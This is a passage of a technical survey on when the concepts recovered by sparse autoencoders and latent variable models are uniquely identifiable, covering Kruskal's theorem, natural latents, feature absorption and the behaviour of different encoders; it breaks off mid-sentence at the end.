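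Additivity can show which pair of concepts is right. If each concept adds a fixed nonzero vector to the mean, the means of "neither" and "both" have the same sum as the means of "cat only" and "car only", so the four means form a parallelogram. Neither of the other two pairs of concepts can then be additive. But the means of a single four-valued concept could also happen to form a parallelogram.

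Kivva and colleagues instead divide the features into several measured variables that are independent given the concepts, and assume that each concept influences only some of them. They count the clusters in each group of measured variables. If all combinations of concept values occur and different combinations have different effects, this count equals the number of values of each concept that influences the group, multiplied together. For example, suppose two measured variables have two clusters each but four as a pair. A single four-valued concept that influenced both would produce four clusters in each, so there must be two binary concepts.

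Two further conditions are conventions for choosing between accounts that fit equally well. Concepts that influence exactly the same measured variables count as one, and otherwise the most finely divided account is chosen. Kivva and colleagues also rule out any concept whose measured variables are all influenced by one other concept. Suppose that "cat" influences both measured variables and "car" only the second. Replacing "car" with "exactly one of cat and car" leaves the same pattern of influence, so we cannot tell from the counts which pair is right.

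Under these conditions, the clusters determine the concepts, their joint distribution and which measured variables each concept influences. The concepts can be strongly dependent, which ICA does not allow. But the theorem requires every combination of concepts to occur, so it does not cover pairs such as dog and poodle. In 600 simulations on artificial data, with true graphs of 3 to 25 arrows, the average number of errors per graph was at most 1.33 at every problem size.

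This is harder to apply to a layer because the result depends on the choice of axes. Suppose cat moves z by 1 along the first axis, car moves it by 2 along the second, and the noise is small and equal in all directions. Each coordinate has two clusters, and the pair has four. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, each coordinate has four clusters, and the same rules give a single four-valued concept. The choice of measured variables therefore needs its own justification. Unlike arbitrary coordinates, activation vectors from different places in a text might qualify.

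### Three measurements of the same concept

Measuring a concept several times can also replace assumptions about the shape of the noise. In the two-by-two example, all three models made a unit silent on half of the inputs. Now suppose there are three such units, which respond to the concept with the same probabilities but have independent noise. Under Model 1, two given units are both silent with probability 3/4 · (2/3)² = 1/3. The other entries follow in the same way:

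| | One given unit silent | Two given units silent | All three silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| Model 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Model 3 | 1/2 | 5/16 | 7/32 |

Two units are enough to tell these three models apart, but not to rule out every alternative to Model 1. A concept with two equally common values, which silence a unit with probabilities of about 0.79 and 0.21, also leaves one unit silent with probability 1/2 and two units both silent with probability 1/3. A third unit rules out this alternative, because the two-valued concept would silence all three units with probability 1/4, whereas Model 1 gives 2/9. A two-valued concept has three unknown numbers, and three units are enough to determine them, though not which value is which.

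The general result is due to the mathematician Joseph Kruskal, and Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, apply it to many kinds of models. Let a concept have r values, and let three measurements be independent given the concept, each with its own kernel. The joint probabilities of two measurements form a matrix, which we can usually factor in many ways. The third measurement provides a second matrix with the same hidden factors. For two different outcomes of the third measurement, the joint probabilities of the first two are

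A = M₁DM₂ᵀ and A′ = M₁D′M₂ᵀ.

Column i of M₁ is the distribution of the first measurement when the concept has its i-th value. M₂ does the same for the second measurement, and D and D′ are diagonal. If all these matrices are invertible, then

A(A′)⁻¹ = M₁D(D′)⁻¹M₁⁻¹.

The columns of M₁ are therefore eigenvectors of a matrix we can compute from P. If the eigenvalues all differ, the eigenvectors are unique up to scale, and the scale is fixed because the probabilities in each column sum to 1.

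Kruskal's condition is weaker. For each measurement j, let Iⱼ be the largest number such that every set of Iⱼ of its r distributions is linearly independent. The model is unique up to the names of the concept values if I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2.

If there are more than three measurements, we can bundle them into three groups. Allman and colleagues show that 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 on-off units are enough to identify a concept with r values, for almost all choices of the probabilities, so 21 units are enough for 1,024 values. Infinitely many solutions can remain even when P has more free numbers than there are unknowns, as typically happens with three concept values and four on-off units (14 unknowns and 15 free numbers). Allman and colleagues also extend the result to continuous measurements whose distributions can have almost any shape, under a mild regularity condition. So if we know r, we can use three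 measurements instead of assuming that the components are normal.

*Blessing of Dependence* (2022) uses Kruskal's theorem to show that a model with several binary concepts is identifiable when each concept has at least three measured variables of its own. This also helps with the problem of clusters and concepts, because the concepts can be separated by which variables they influence.

All these results require the measurements to be independent given the concepts. Three coordinates that respond to cats fail this requirement if they also respond to lighting, because they will then vary together even among pictures with the same value of "cat". We would have to include the lighting in the concept to restore independence.

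### Natural latents

A concept that makes measurements independent must account for everything they share, but it can also contain irrelevant detail. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, add a condition that excludes such detail. They consider two agents who make the same predictions about some observations, which makes their models feature equivalent in our terms, but who explain the observations with different hidden variables. They ask when one agent's variable must be a function of the other's.

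Divide the features into two parts, z₁ and z₂. A hidden variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: z₁ and z₂ are independent given the variable.
- Redundancy: we can recover the variable from z₁ alone and also from z₂ alone.

One example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, where the parts are two well-separated regions of the gas. Measuring either region gives almost the same temperature, and once we know the temperature, we learn almost nothing more about one region from the detailed state of the other.

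Any two natural latents over the same parts contain the same information. Let c satisfy mediation and c′ satisfy redundancy, so that c′ = f₁(z₁) = f₂(z₂). If we fix c, then z₁ and z₂ are independent, and so are f₁(z₁) and f₂(z₂). Since both equal c′, c′ is independent of itself once c is fixed, which is possible only if it is constant. So c determines c′. Natural latents satisfy both conditions, so any two of them determine each other and differ only by a one-to-one recoding.

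The argument also works approximately. Let ε_med be a limit on the information that z₁ and z₂ share once we know c, and let ε_red be a limit on the uncertainty about c′ that remains after seeing either part. Writing H for entropy and I for shared information,

H(c′ | c) = I(c′; z₁ | c) + H(c′ | c, z₁),
I(c′; z₁ | c) ≤ I(z₁; z₂ | c) + H(c′ | z₂),

and therefore H(c′ | c) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with a coin of unknown bias, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips the coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The bias makes the two batches independent, so ε_med is 0. The second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. By the theorem, the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

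Two parts are enough because redundancy is a strong condition. In Model 1, the two concept values are equally likely given one active unit, so the concept is not redundant. Wentworth and Lorell prove that no weaker condition can guarantee translation between the two agents. The other agent could choose either z₁ or z₂ as the hidden variable, because each satisfies mediation. A variable that is a function of every such choice must therefore be recoverable from each part.

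Natural latents often do not exist. If z₁ and z₂ are normal with correlation 0.5, only a constant can be recovered exactly from each, and a constant does not make them independent. When a natural latent does exist, it is unique only up to one-to-one recoding, which can still be a problem. If two parts of a picture each reveal whether it contains a cat and whether it contains a car, the natural latent is a four-valued variable recording both answers. The uniqueness theorem does not determine which of the three pairs in the earlier table to split this variable into, or whether to split it at all.

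### Ambiguity that shrinks with more measurements

Continuous concepts are harder to identify from on-off units, since each unit's distribution determines only one average. Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, study what happens as the number of units grows. In their model, unit j is active with probability

f(βⱼ + αⱼᵀc),

where f is a known increasing function, such as the logistic function, and the units are independent given the concepts c. The concept distribution Q can have almost any shape. They scale the concepts to have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlations.

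They first prove that exact identifiability fails for almost every choice of the parameters αⱼ and βⱼ. We can make any sufficiently small change to the parameters and adjust Q to keep P exactly the same. With p units, P has only 2ᵖ − 1 free numbers, while Q has infinitely many degrees of freedom. In one example, the concept is standard normal and one βⱼ changes slightly. Adjusting the concept's density only between −1 and 1 restores P. Fixing any finite number of moments of Q does not restore identifiability.

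But the possible changes become extremely small as p grows. Cui and Xu bound the largest difference between equivalent parameters, apart from rotations, by

C·exp(−c₀(log p)²),

where C and c₀ are positive constants. This falls faster than any power of 1/p. Their proof uses the other units to estimate the concept values for each input, and then corrects the remaining error to higher and higher order. In a numerical example with one concept and six units, they could rescale all the αⱼ by a factor that differed from 1 by only about 10⁻³⁴ before P had to change. The ambiguity was larger with three concepts. It also shrinks much more slowly for Q itself, for which their bound is proportional to 1/√p.

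An ambiguity this small hardly matters for estimating parameters, so a failure of exact identifiability is not always a practical problem. The rotations, however, do not shrink. They include the change from cat and car to cat+car and cat−car, so identifying the individual concepts still requires a further assumption, such as that the concepts are independent and non-Gaussian. Cui and Xu also treat the number of concepts as given, and show that a model with an additional weak concept can produce the same P. The result requires that each direction in concept space influence the units strongly enough on average, and that the number of concepts stay fixed as p grows. It therefore does not cover superposition, where concepts outnumber coordinates.

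## Which solution the sparse autoencoder objective prefers

Uniqueness theorems describe which explanations fit the feature distribution P. Training an SAE also minimises a loss, which can differ between two explanations that fit P equally well. Even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, training then returns the explanation with the lower loss, which may not be the true one.

### The loss as a search for the most probable code

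Squires and Ravikumar show how the usual loss follows from a particular latent concept model. The mixing multiplies the code c by a dictionary G and adds independent Gaussian noise with variance σ² to each coordinate. The concepts are independent, and each has a Laplace density proportional to exp(−α|cᵢ|). By Bayes' rule,

log H(c | z) = −‖z − Gc‖²/(2σ²) − α Σ|cᵢ| + constant,

where the constant does not depend on c. Statisticians call the code with the highest posterior probability the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate. If we multiply by −2σ² and write λ = σ²α, we see that it is the code that minimises

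‖z − Gc‖² + 2λ Σ|cᵢ|.

This is the squared error plus the penalty on the sum of the code's entries. (SAE codes are usually non-negative, so the absolute values make no difference.)

The zeros in the code come from the minimisation, not the assumed concepts, since a Laplace variable has zero probability of being exactly zero. Suppose the dictionary has one atom, of length 1, and z is r times that atom. The best weight is r − λ, or zero if r is below λ. With λ = 0.1, every amount below 0.1 becomes zero in the code and every other amount is 0.1 too low, even if the dictionary is correct.

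The derivation treats the dictionary as fixed. When we train the dictionary too, minimising the loss is no longer the same as fitting P. The likelihood P(z) adds up the contributions of every code that could have produced z, so it is the same for feature-equivalent models. The SAE loss uses only one code per input, so doubling the length of every atom and halving the codes leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the penalty. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of every atom at 1, or by multiplying each weight in the penalty by the length of its atom. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that both versions have the same optima up to scale.

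Squires and Ravikumar also connect the joint training of encoder and dictionary to a standard upper bound on the negative log likelihood. They take the limit in which the extractor returns a single code instead of a distribution over codes. Their limiting formula contains only the squared error, but it should also contain the term −log Q, which gives the penalty. The bound also becomes infinitely loose in this limit, so minimising what remains does not guarantee a good fit to P.

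### A parent and a child

We can see the effect with dogs and poodles. Let a and b be perpendicular directions of length 1. A picture without a dog gives z = 0, a dog that isn't a poodle gives z = a, and a poodle gives z = a + b, because a poodle is also a dog. The true dictionary is {a, b}. A rival dictionary, {a, (a + b)/√2}, has an atom that points in the direction of the poodle vector, a + b.

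| Picture | z | True code | Sum of true code | Rival code | Sum of rival code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dog | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Other dog | a | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Poodle | a + b | (1, 1) | 2 | (0, √2) | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every picture exactly, but the rival's sum is 0.59 lower for each poodle. Nothing in the loss offsets this difference, so the rival has the lower loss however rare poodles are. This is still true when λ is large enough to make the reconstructions inexact, at least up to λ = 1.

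No dictionary of any size can reconstruct these pictures exactly with a lower sparsity penalty than the rival. Atoms of length 1 with weights cᵢ add up to a vector whose length is at most Σ|cᵢ|, so the penalty Σ|cᵢ| for an exact code of z is at least ‖z‖. The rival reaches this minimum for all three kinds of picture. Adding a constant offset to the reconstruction does not lower the average penalty if most pictures contain no dog, because zero is then the point with the smallest average distance to the activation vectors.

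The two dictionaries lead to different edits. Setting "dog" to zero in a poodle picture changes a + b to b under the true dictionary, but changes nothing under the rival, because the dog atom's weight is already zero. Setting "poodle" to zero instead leaves a under the true dictionary, but the rival removes the dog component too and leaves nothing.

Researchers call this pattern feature absorption. In an example Dorrell takes from David Chanin and colleagues, an atom for words starting with S is not active on the word "short", which has its own atom. In the related pattern of feature splitting, a larger SAE replaces a broad atom with several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues found that an atom for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into atoms for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64. Dorrell treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the narrow categories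 is "none of the others". For example, the rival's first atom stands for "dog other than a poodle".

A one-step ReLU encoder can produce the rival's codes. For the dog atom it can use the weights a − b, which give 1 on a and 0 on a + b. For the poodle atom it can use √2·b, which gives 0 on a and √2 on a + b. These dog weights differ from the dog atom, which is a. *sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption* makes a similar argument for a simplified SAE with separate encoder and decoder weights. If the encoder had to use the atoms as its weights, the rival would no longer reconstruct the pictures. On a, its code would be (1, 0.71), and the poodle atom would add unwanted b to the reconstruction.

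### What every optimum must satisfy

Dorrell generalises the example without assuming anything about how the data were generated. The analysis uses the best possible code for every input, so its results describe the loss and not the limits of a particular encoder. Dorrell derives conditions that every local optimum must satisfy.

A short calculation shows why a parent and its child cannot both have their own atoms. Suppose g₁ is an atom for "dog" and g₂ an atom for "poodle", that their cosine is κ, and that g₂ is never active without g₁. For a small ε, replace c₁ with c₁ − εc₂ and g₂ with g₂ + εg₁. The reconstruction stays the same:

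(c₁ − εc₂)g₁ + c₂(g₂ + εg₁) = c₁g₁ + c₂g₂.

The weight on "dog" falls by εc₂. The new poodle atom is longer than 1 by about εκ, so scaling it back to length 1 raises its weight by about εκc₂. The sum of the weights therefore falls by about ε(1 − κ)c₂. This decrease is positive unless the two atoms coincide, so the original pair cannot be an optimum.

The new weight on "dog" must not be negative, so "dog" must be active whenever "poodle" is. The amount of "dog" also cannot be arbitrarily small relative to the amount of "poodle". Any finite dataset that meets the first requirement also meets the second, but a continuous distribution may not.

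For the general condition, let mⱼ be the average weight of atom j, and define uⱼ = (cⱼ − mⱼ)/mⱼ. If atom j is sometimes inactive, the lowest value of uⱼ is −1. At an optimum, minus the cosine between atom j and another atom i must lie between the smallest and largest values of uⱼ on the inputs where atom i is inactive. The full condition covers all atoms at once by requiring the vector of negative cosines between atom i and every atom to lie in the convex hull of the vectors u on those inputs, the smallest convex set that contains them.

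Suppose the poodle atom has weight 1 on 0.1 per cent of inputs and 0 on the rest. Then u is 999 when the atom is active and −1 when it is not. On inputs without a dog, u is always −1, so the cosine between "dog" and "poodle" would have to be 1. If the two concepts were independent, u would take both values on those inputs, and the pairwise condition would allow any angle.

The condition depends more on the range each concept covers while others are absent than on correlation. Strongly correlated concepts can meet it if each one still covers its full range when the other is inactive. Mutually exclusive categories meet it at any angle if each is absent from at least half of the inputs. Absorption and splitting can therefore produce stable solutions, because both turn a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories.

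Leaving the child out of the dictionary doesn't solve the problem. Dorrell shows that if "poodle" has no atom, the optimal dog atom must include some of the poodle direction, even if the true directions are perpendicular. In our example, if dogs are rare, half of them are poodles and the penalty is small, the best single atom lies about 32 degrees from a, towards b.

Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and found no violations in 14 million pairs of atoms. The same SAE did violate the condition on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. On French text, an atom for French loan words was active whenever an atom for words like "as" was. The test is therefore an easy way to check whether a dictionary suits a new dataset. But passing it is weak evidence that the atoms are the true concepts, since in the dog example the rival dictionary passes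 and the true one fails. For the same reason, finding no parent-child pairs in an SAE is not evidence that the network lacks hierarchies.

### How far splitting can go

An SAE with spare atoms can merge even independent concepts. Suppose cat and car have perpendicular directions g₁ and g₂, and some pictures contain one unit of each. Reconstructing such a picture with the atoms g₁ and g₂ gives a sparsity penalty of 2. Adding a third atom along g₁ + g₂ reduces the penalty to 1.41 and leaves the separate cat and car atoms inactive on these pictures. Dorrell credits Till with the general argument that an SAE with enough atoms should represent combinations of concepts instead of individual concepts.

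The same saving is possible whenever an input uses two atoms that point in different directions. With enough atoms, some optimum therefore uses only one atom for each input, a result Dorrell takes from earlier work on matrix factorisation. With N inputs, N(N + 1)/2 atoms are also enough to make every local optimum global, although nobody could train a dictionary that wide on billions of inputs.

Several inputs can share an atom if they lie on the same ray from the offset, and inputs within a distance λ of the offset need no atom. In one test, Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 atoms on points arranged in a cross. Only four atoms were ever active, one for each arm. When the amounts of cat and car vary continuously, however, the pictures containing both lie on infinitely many rays between g₁ and g₂, so any finite dictionary can be split further. The uniqueness theorems for sparse codes avoid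 this problem by fixing the number of atoms.

A single concept can also split into two atoms. Dorrell solves the case in which z varies along one line. When the penalty is small, the optimum has one atom if more than half of the inputs share the lowest or highest value. Otherwise it has two atoms that point in opposite directions, because one non-negative weight cannot represent changes both ways from a typical value. This may explain the pairs of opposite, frequently active atoms that other researchers found in SAEs for Gemma 2. The pairs disappeared when the codes were allowed to be negative.

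### Losses without a penalty

The penalty is responsible for the preference for the rival dictionary in the dog example. Some SAEs have no penalty, and theories of these SAEs reach different conclusions. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, assume independent, identically distributed concepts and an encoder that uses the atoms as its weights. With neither a penalty nor offsets, the loss is

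E‖z − D·σ(Dᵀz)‖²,

where σ is ReLU or a similar function. They show that the true dictionary minimises this loss if overlapping concept directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons. But the codes can still be wrong.

In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and the amounts 0.5, 1 and 0.8. The neural features are z = (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE's code is (0.5, 0.2, 0). The second concept's amount has shrunk from 1 to 0.2, so it seems weaker than the first, and the third concept has disappeared. The code reconstructs z exactly, though they present this as a failure of the SAE. No other extractor could do better from z alone, because the amounts (0.5, 0.2, 0) would have produced the same features. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* makes the general point that a correct dictionary and exact reconstruction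 do not guarantee correct codes.

In the second example, part of the failure comes from the encoder. The three directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and their amounts are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0), which does not reconstruct z. Since the three directions add up to zero, we can subtract 0.3 from every amount without changing z, so the code (0.4, 0.2, 0) is exact. A better encoder would find this code, but it still could not recover the original amounts.

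Cui and colleagues prove that the codes become correct as the probability that a concept is absent approaches 1. Two concepts then almost never occur together, so they rarely interfere with each other. If the SAE has exactly as many atoms as there are concepts, the solution is also unique up to order.

The proof requires the cosine between any two concept directions to be zero or negative. At most 2p directions in p dimensions can satisfy this, so a layer with 4,096 coordinates could have at most 8,192 such concepts, far fewer than the number of atoms in many SAEs. The paper's simulation uses 200 concepts in 20 dimensions, where the limit is 40, but it still shows the predicted trend, with each atom responding to fewer concepts as sparsity increases.

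They also propose giving different coordinates different weights in the squared error. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, this added 3.8 percentage points to the average score for how well a language model could describe the atoms. Weighting may help when the reconstruction is inexact, but it cannot distinguish between two dictionaries that both reconstruct z exactly, because their errors are zero whatever the weights.

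In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) allow separate encoder and decoder weights, leave out the penalty, and approximate the loss by considering each concept only on inputs where it appears alone. This approximate loss is zero exactly when the SAE reconstructs every concept direction on its own. They point out that an SAE can do this without recovering any of the true directions.

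A two-dimensional example shows how. Let cat and car have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the encoder compute

a₁ = 2c₁ + c₂ and a₂ = c₁ + 2c₂.

Both weights are non-negative, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The atoms (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3) reconstruct every picture exactly, although neither has the same direction as cat or car. With the atoms scaled to length 1, the weights for one unit of cat sum to about 2.24, compared with 1 under the true dictionary, so a penalty on this sum would rule this solution out. Allowing only one active atom would also rule it out, because an atom can reconstruct a concept alone only if it has the same direction as the concept.

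Tang and colleagues also study solutions where training can get stuck. In their example, one atom responds equally to two perpendicular concepts, while a second atom is never active. No change to the decoder alone lowers the loss, and neither does any small change to the encoder alone. The loss is 1, although another solution has a loss of 0. They call this a spurious partial minimum and show that such minima are common. Restarting inactive atoms helped when they trained an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, as one would expect if the problem were optimisation.

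Tang and colleagues classify absorption as a partial minimum, whereas Dorrell finds it at the optimum. The two analyses model hierarchy differently. Tang and colleagues treat "dog" as a group of breeds, each with its own direction. An atom for all dogs then responds to several concepts and cannot reconstruct each breed exactly, so giving the border collie its own atom is only a partial step towards a better solution. In Dorrell's analysis, "dog" has its own direction, and the penalty makes it worthwhile to switch the dog atom off. This effect cannot appear in Tang and colleagues' approximate loss, which gives no weight to a child concept that never appears without its parent.

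*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* takes a position between these two. It attributes merging and splitting to the population-level objective, but absorption to the order in which an SAE learns its atoms, since earlier atoms change what remains for later ones to explain.

Tang and colleagues tested several SAEs on artificial data with 1,000 concepts in 768 dimensions. A TopK SAE, which keeps only the k largest entries of each code, recovered 85 per cent of the directions with a cosine above 0.95, while a ReLU SAE recovered none. Part of this gap may arise because they compared the true directions with the encoder's weights rather than with the atoms. As in the dog example, the encoder's weights can differ from the corresponding atom even when the atom is correct. The data also had about ten active concepts per input, while the theory assumes an average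 of at most one.

A training procedure can succeed even if its loss has other minima. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) presents an algorithm that adjusts each atom's offset during training, so that the atom is rarely active but does not stop activating altogether. A variant gives different groups of atoms different target frequencies to allow for both common and rare concepts. The paper proves that the basic algorithm recovers all the true concepts if the data follow its statistical model and meet certain conditions. The proof does not show that every solution with a low loss recovers them. The researchers also tested the variant on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and it gave more consistent results than the methods they compared it with.

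### What each encoder can find

The encoder limits the possible solutions further. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual encoders in two steps. The encoder first computes v = Wz plus an offset. In the simplest cases, it then projects v onto the nearest point in a set of allowed codes. The set contains all non-negative vectors for ReLU, and only those with at most k nonzero entries for TopK. JumpReLU leaves an entry unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise, which takes a combination of two such projections.

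For example, let v = (1, 0.4, −0.2). ReLU returns (1, 0.4, 0). TopK with k = 1 returns (1, 0, 0), and so does JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5.

Each atom in a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder is active on one side of a flat boundary. An atom can therefore match a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates the inputs with the concept from all other inputs. If three concepts correspond to small, medium and large values along the same direction, any ReLU atom active on the medium values is also active on the small or the large ones.

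A TopK encoder keeps only the k largest entries of v, so the region where an atom is active can be a narrow cone. Consider four concepts at (1, 0), (3, 3), (3, −3) and (−3, 0). The first lies inside the triangle formed by the others, so no straight line separates it from them. But no other concept lies in its direction, so TopK with k = 1 can give it its own atom. Without offsets, however, TopK cannot separate small, medium and large values along one direction, because multiplying z by a positive number does not change which entries of v are largest.

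TopK also uses the same limit k for every input. Hindupur and colleagues argue that this is unsuitable when concepts have different numbers of dimensions. For instance, language models can represent the days of the week as a circle in a plane, which takes at least two atoms, while one atom may be enough for a simpler concept. ReLU and JumpReLU can use a different number of atoms for each concept. Hindupur and colleagues also designed an SAE, SpaDE, that allows for both curved boundaries and concepts with different numbers of dimensions.

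The choice of k matters in the dog example too. With k = 1, the true dictionary cannot reconstruct a poodle, so only the rival fits exactly. With k = 2, both dictionaries fit exactly, and since a basic TopK SAE has no penalty, they have the same loss.

The intersection theorem does not cover these encoders, because they restrict Q and K jointly. For example, with the three directions at 120 degrees, a one-step ReLU encoder recovers the codes exactly if only one concept is active at a time. It cannot do so if any two can be active together, because the first concept is then present throughout a 240-degree sector of the plane, while a ReLU atom can be active on at most a half-plane. Whether a mixing kernel is allowed can therefore depend on the concept distribution. Squires and Ravikumar suggest treating the encoder as an approximation to the true concept extractor rather than as an additional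 assumption about the concepts.

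## Approximate fits and wrong models

Trained SAEs do not reproduce the feature distribution P exactly. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson and colleagues trained several versions on a small language model, and the reconstructions missed 15 to 18 per cent of the activation vectors' squared length. If no model in the class produces P, the class is misspecified, and a uniqueness theorem does not directly apply because it covers only models that produce P.

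Training still returns a dictionary, ideally one with the lowest loss. Whether that dictionary is unique depends on P and the loss function as well as on the class, so many dictionaries can share the lowest loss even if every model in the class is identifiable.

### Seven atoms on a circle

Suppose a layer has two coordinates and its features are spread evenly over a circle of radius 1. We fit each feature with a non-negative multiple of one of seven atoms of length 1. This class of models is identifiable, because any model in it that uses all its atoms puts the features on seven rays from the origin, and the rays show where the atoms point. But no model in the class produces features spread evenly over a circle.

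If z is at an angle θ from the nearest atom, the best weight is cos θ, which leaves a squared error of sin²θ. Integrating over the gap between two neighbouring atoms, with angle g between them, gives (g − sin g)/2. The seven gaps add up to 2π, so the mean squared error is

1/2 − (sin g₁ + … + sin g₇)/(4π).

Because the sine is concave between 0 and π, the sum of sines is largest when all the gaps are equal. The lowest possible error is therefore

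1/2 − (7/4π) sin(2π/7) ≈ 0.064.

This calculation doesn't determine where the first atom points. Rotating all seven atoms together by any angle leaves the gaps and the error unchanged, so infinitely many dictionaries tie for the best fit. More data would not help choose between them, since we have already used the exact distribution.

Tied dictionaries can have similar atoms but use them on different inputs. If we rotate the atoms by half the gap between neighbors, about 26 degrees, the cosine between each atom and its counterpart is 0.90, but the two dictionaries use corresponding atoms on only half of the inputs.

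Using m atoms instead of seven reduces the error to roughly π²/(3m²), but the tie remains. Allowing two active atoms with weights of either sign makes the fit exact, but then any two non-parallel atoms in the plane fit equally well. All these dictionaries span the same plane and have nothing else in common.

The exact tie depends on the symmetry of the circle. Suppose the density of the features rises and falls by 10 per cent, with seven evenly spaced peaks. The error of an evenly spaced dictionary then ranges from 0.061 to 0.068, depending on its rotation. There is now a best rotation, but only by a small margin, so a training run that stops slightly short of the optimum could return a different one.

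### Curved concepts in a language model

Something similar may happen in real networks. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) studied layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B using sentences in which one quantity varied. The activation vectors for the days of the week formed a loop, and those for colours formed a curved surface. The network seems to use these shapes, because gradually moving an activation vector from one day's average to the next smoothly changed the probabilities of the possible answers.

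They then trained five kinds of SAE on 500 million tokens and analysed those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. On average, the SAEs needed many more atoms to represent a curve than the number of dimensions it occupies. Individual atoms covered overlapping stretches of the curve. Among the atoms representing calendar years, some responded to the last digit and others to the decade.

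Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this could explain why training runs disagree, since there may be several equally valid ways to cover the same curve with atoms. The circle shows that this is possible in principle, but it is unclear how much of the disagreement it explains. Days of the week form seven clusters, which could fix the positions of seven atoms, whereas years and colours leave more freedom in where atoms can go.

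If the explanation is right, groups of atoms may be more meaningful than single atoms. Bhalla and colleagues looked for such groups by fitting an Ising model. After accounting for the other atoms, the model gives each pair a positive coupling if the two tend to be active together, or a negative one if they tend to exclude each other. The seven atoms on the circle always exclude one another, so negative couplings would link them. In one SAE, the method found groups for temperature, colours, political bias and uncertainty in scientific measurements without using labels. But the researchers consider the method unreliable, because atoms that respond to several things blur the pattern.

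### One dictionary, two sets of codes

Nelson and colleagues formally define agreement between training runs. Suppose two SAEs, with encoders f and f′ and dictionaries D and D′, are trained independently on unlimited data. They are nearly identifiable if, after we reorder the atoms of one SAE and flip some of their signs, the codes differ by at most ε_z on almost every input and the dictionaries differ by at most ε_D. If the codes are bounded, large enough tolerances always satisfy this definition, so it is informative only when the tolerances are small.

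The definition covers the codes as well as the dictionary because agreement on the dictionary is not enough. Theorem 3.2 proves this with a special dictionary that has at least four atoms in one plane. For example, ignoring their lengths, the four could point along (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, ½) and (½, 1). Then

(3, 3) = 3·(1, 0) + 3·(0, 1) = 2·(1, ½) + 2·(½, 1),

so an encoder with two active atoms could use either pair. For every continuous encoder, the theorem constructs another that gives exactly the same reconstructions but, on some inputs that involve this plane, activates different atoms.

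This is the familiar ambiguity of a dictionary with a low spark. The theorem doesn't prove the broader claim in the paper's abstract, that different training runs are likely to produce different dictionaries and codes. All the atoms of the theorem's dictionary lie in a subspace with only as many dimensions as there are active atoms, and the theorem does not cover which encoder training would find. The broader claim needs support from experiments.

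### Keeping codes apart when the fit is inexact

A high spark is not enough when the reconstruction is inexact, because different codes must then give vectors that are far enough apart. The restricted isometry property, which *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes as a standard sufficient condition for identifying codes, requires that

(1 − δ)‖c‖² ≤ ‖Dc‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖c‖²

for every code c with up to a given number of nonzero entries. The dictionary then roughly preserves the lengths of sparse codes.

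Suppose the property holds for up to 2k nonzero entries, with δ below 1. Let c and c′ be two codes with at most k active atoms each, and let both reconstruct z to within a distance ε. Then Dc and Dc′ are at most 2ε apart. Since c − c′ has at most 2k nonzero entries,

‖c − c′‖ ≤ 2ε/√(1 − δ).

If δ is close to 0, the codes can differ by at most slightly more than 2ε. If two atoms have a cosine of 0.9, δ is at least 0.9 and the bound rises to at least 6.3ε. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same argument for a special family of dictionaries, but measures distances by sums of absolute values.

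Checking the property directly is infeasible for a large dictionary. With 4,096 atoms and k = 40, there are about 6 × 10¹⁶⁹ sets of 80 atoms. Nelson and colleagues therefore define an approximate restricted isometry property, which requires the inequality only for combinations that occur. For almost every pair of randomly chosen inputs, the inequality must hold for all codes on the union of the two inputs' active sets. The resulting guarantee applies only to the distribution the inputs came from, because text in another language, for instance, might combine atoms in new ways.

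In practice, they measure an average instead of δ. Their score for a set of 80 atoms is the sum of the squared cosines between one atom and the other 79, averaged over the set. Random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 0.10. A low score is encouraging but doesn't prove that the property holds. If two of the 80 atoms were identical and the rest were perpendicular to them and to each other, the score would be only 0.025, yet we could move weight between the identical atoms without changing the reconstruction.

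### A uniqueness theorem with errors

Theorem 3.6 shows that two SAEs must nearly agree if both have the approximate property and meet three further conditions:

- **Varied combinations:** for every atom, there are two active sets that have only that atom in common, a stricter form of the singleton intersection property. The paper also requires any two atoms to occur in separate active sets, but a later computer-checked proof does without this.
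- **Varied weights:** within each active set, the weights vary in all k dimensions. A number ζ measures how much they vary.
- **Small errors:** the activation vectors have bounded length, and the reconstruction error ε is below a certain limit on every input.

Corresponding atoms, up to sign, then differ by at most 2(1 + 2/α)η, where

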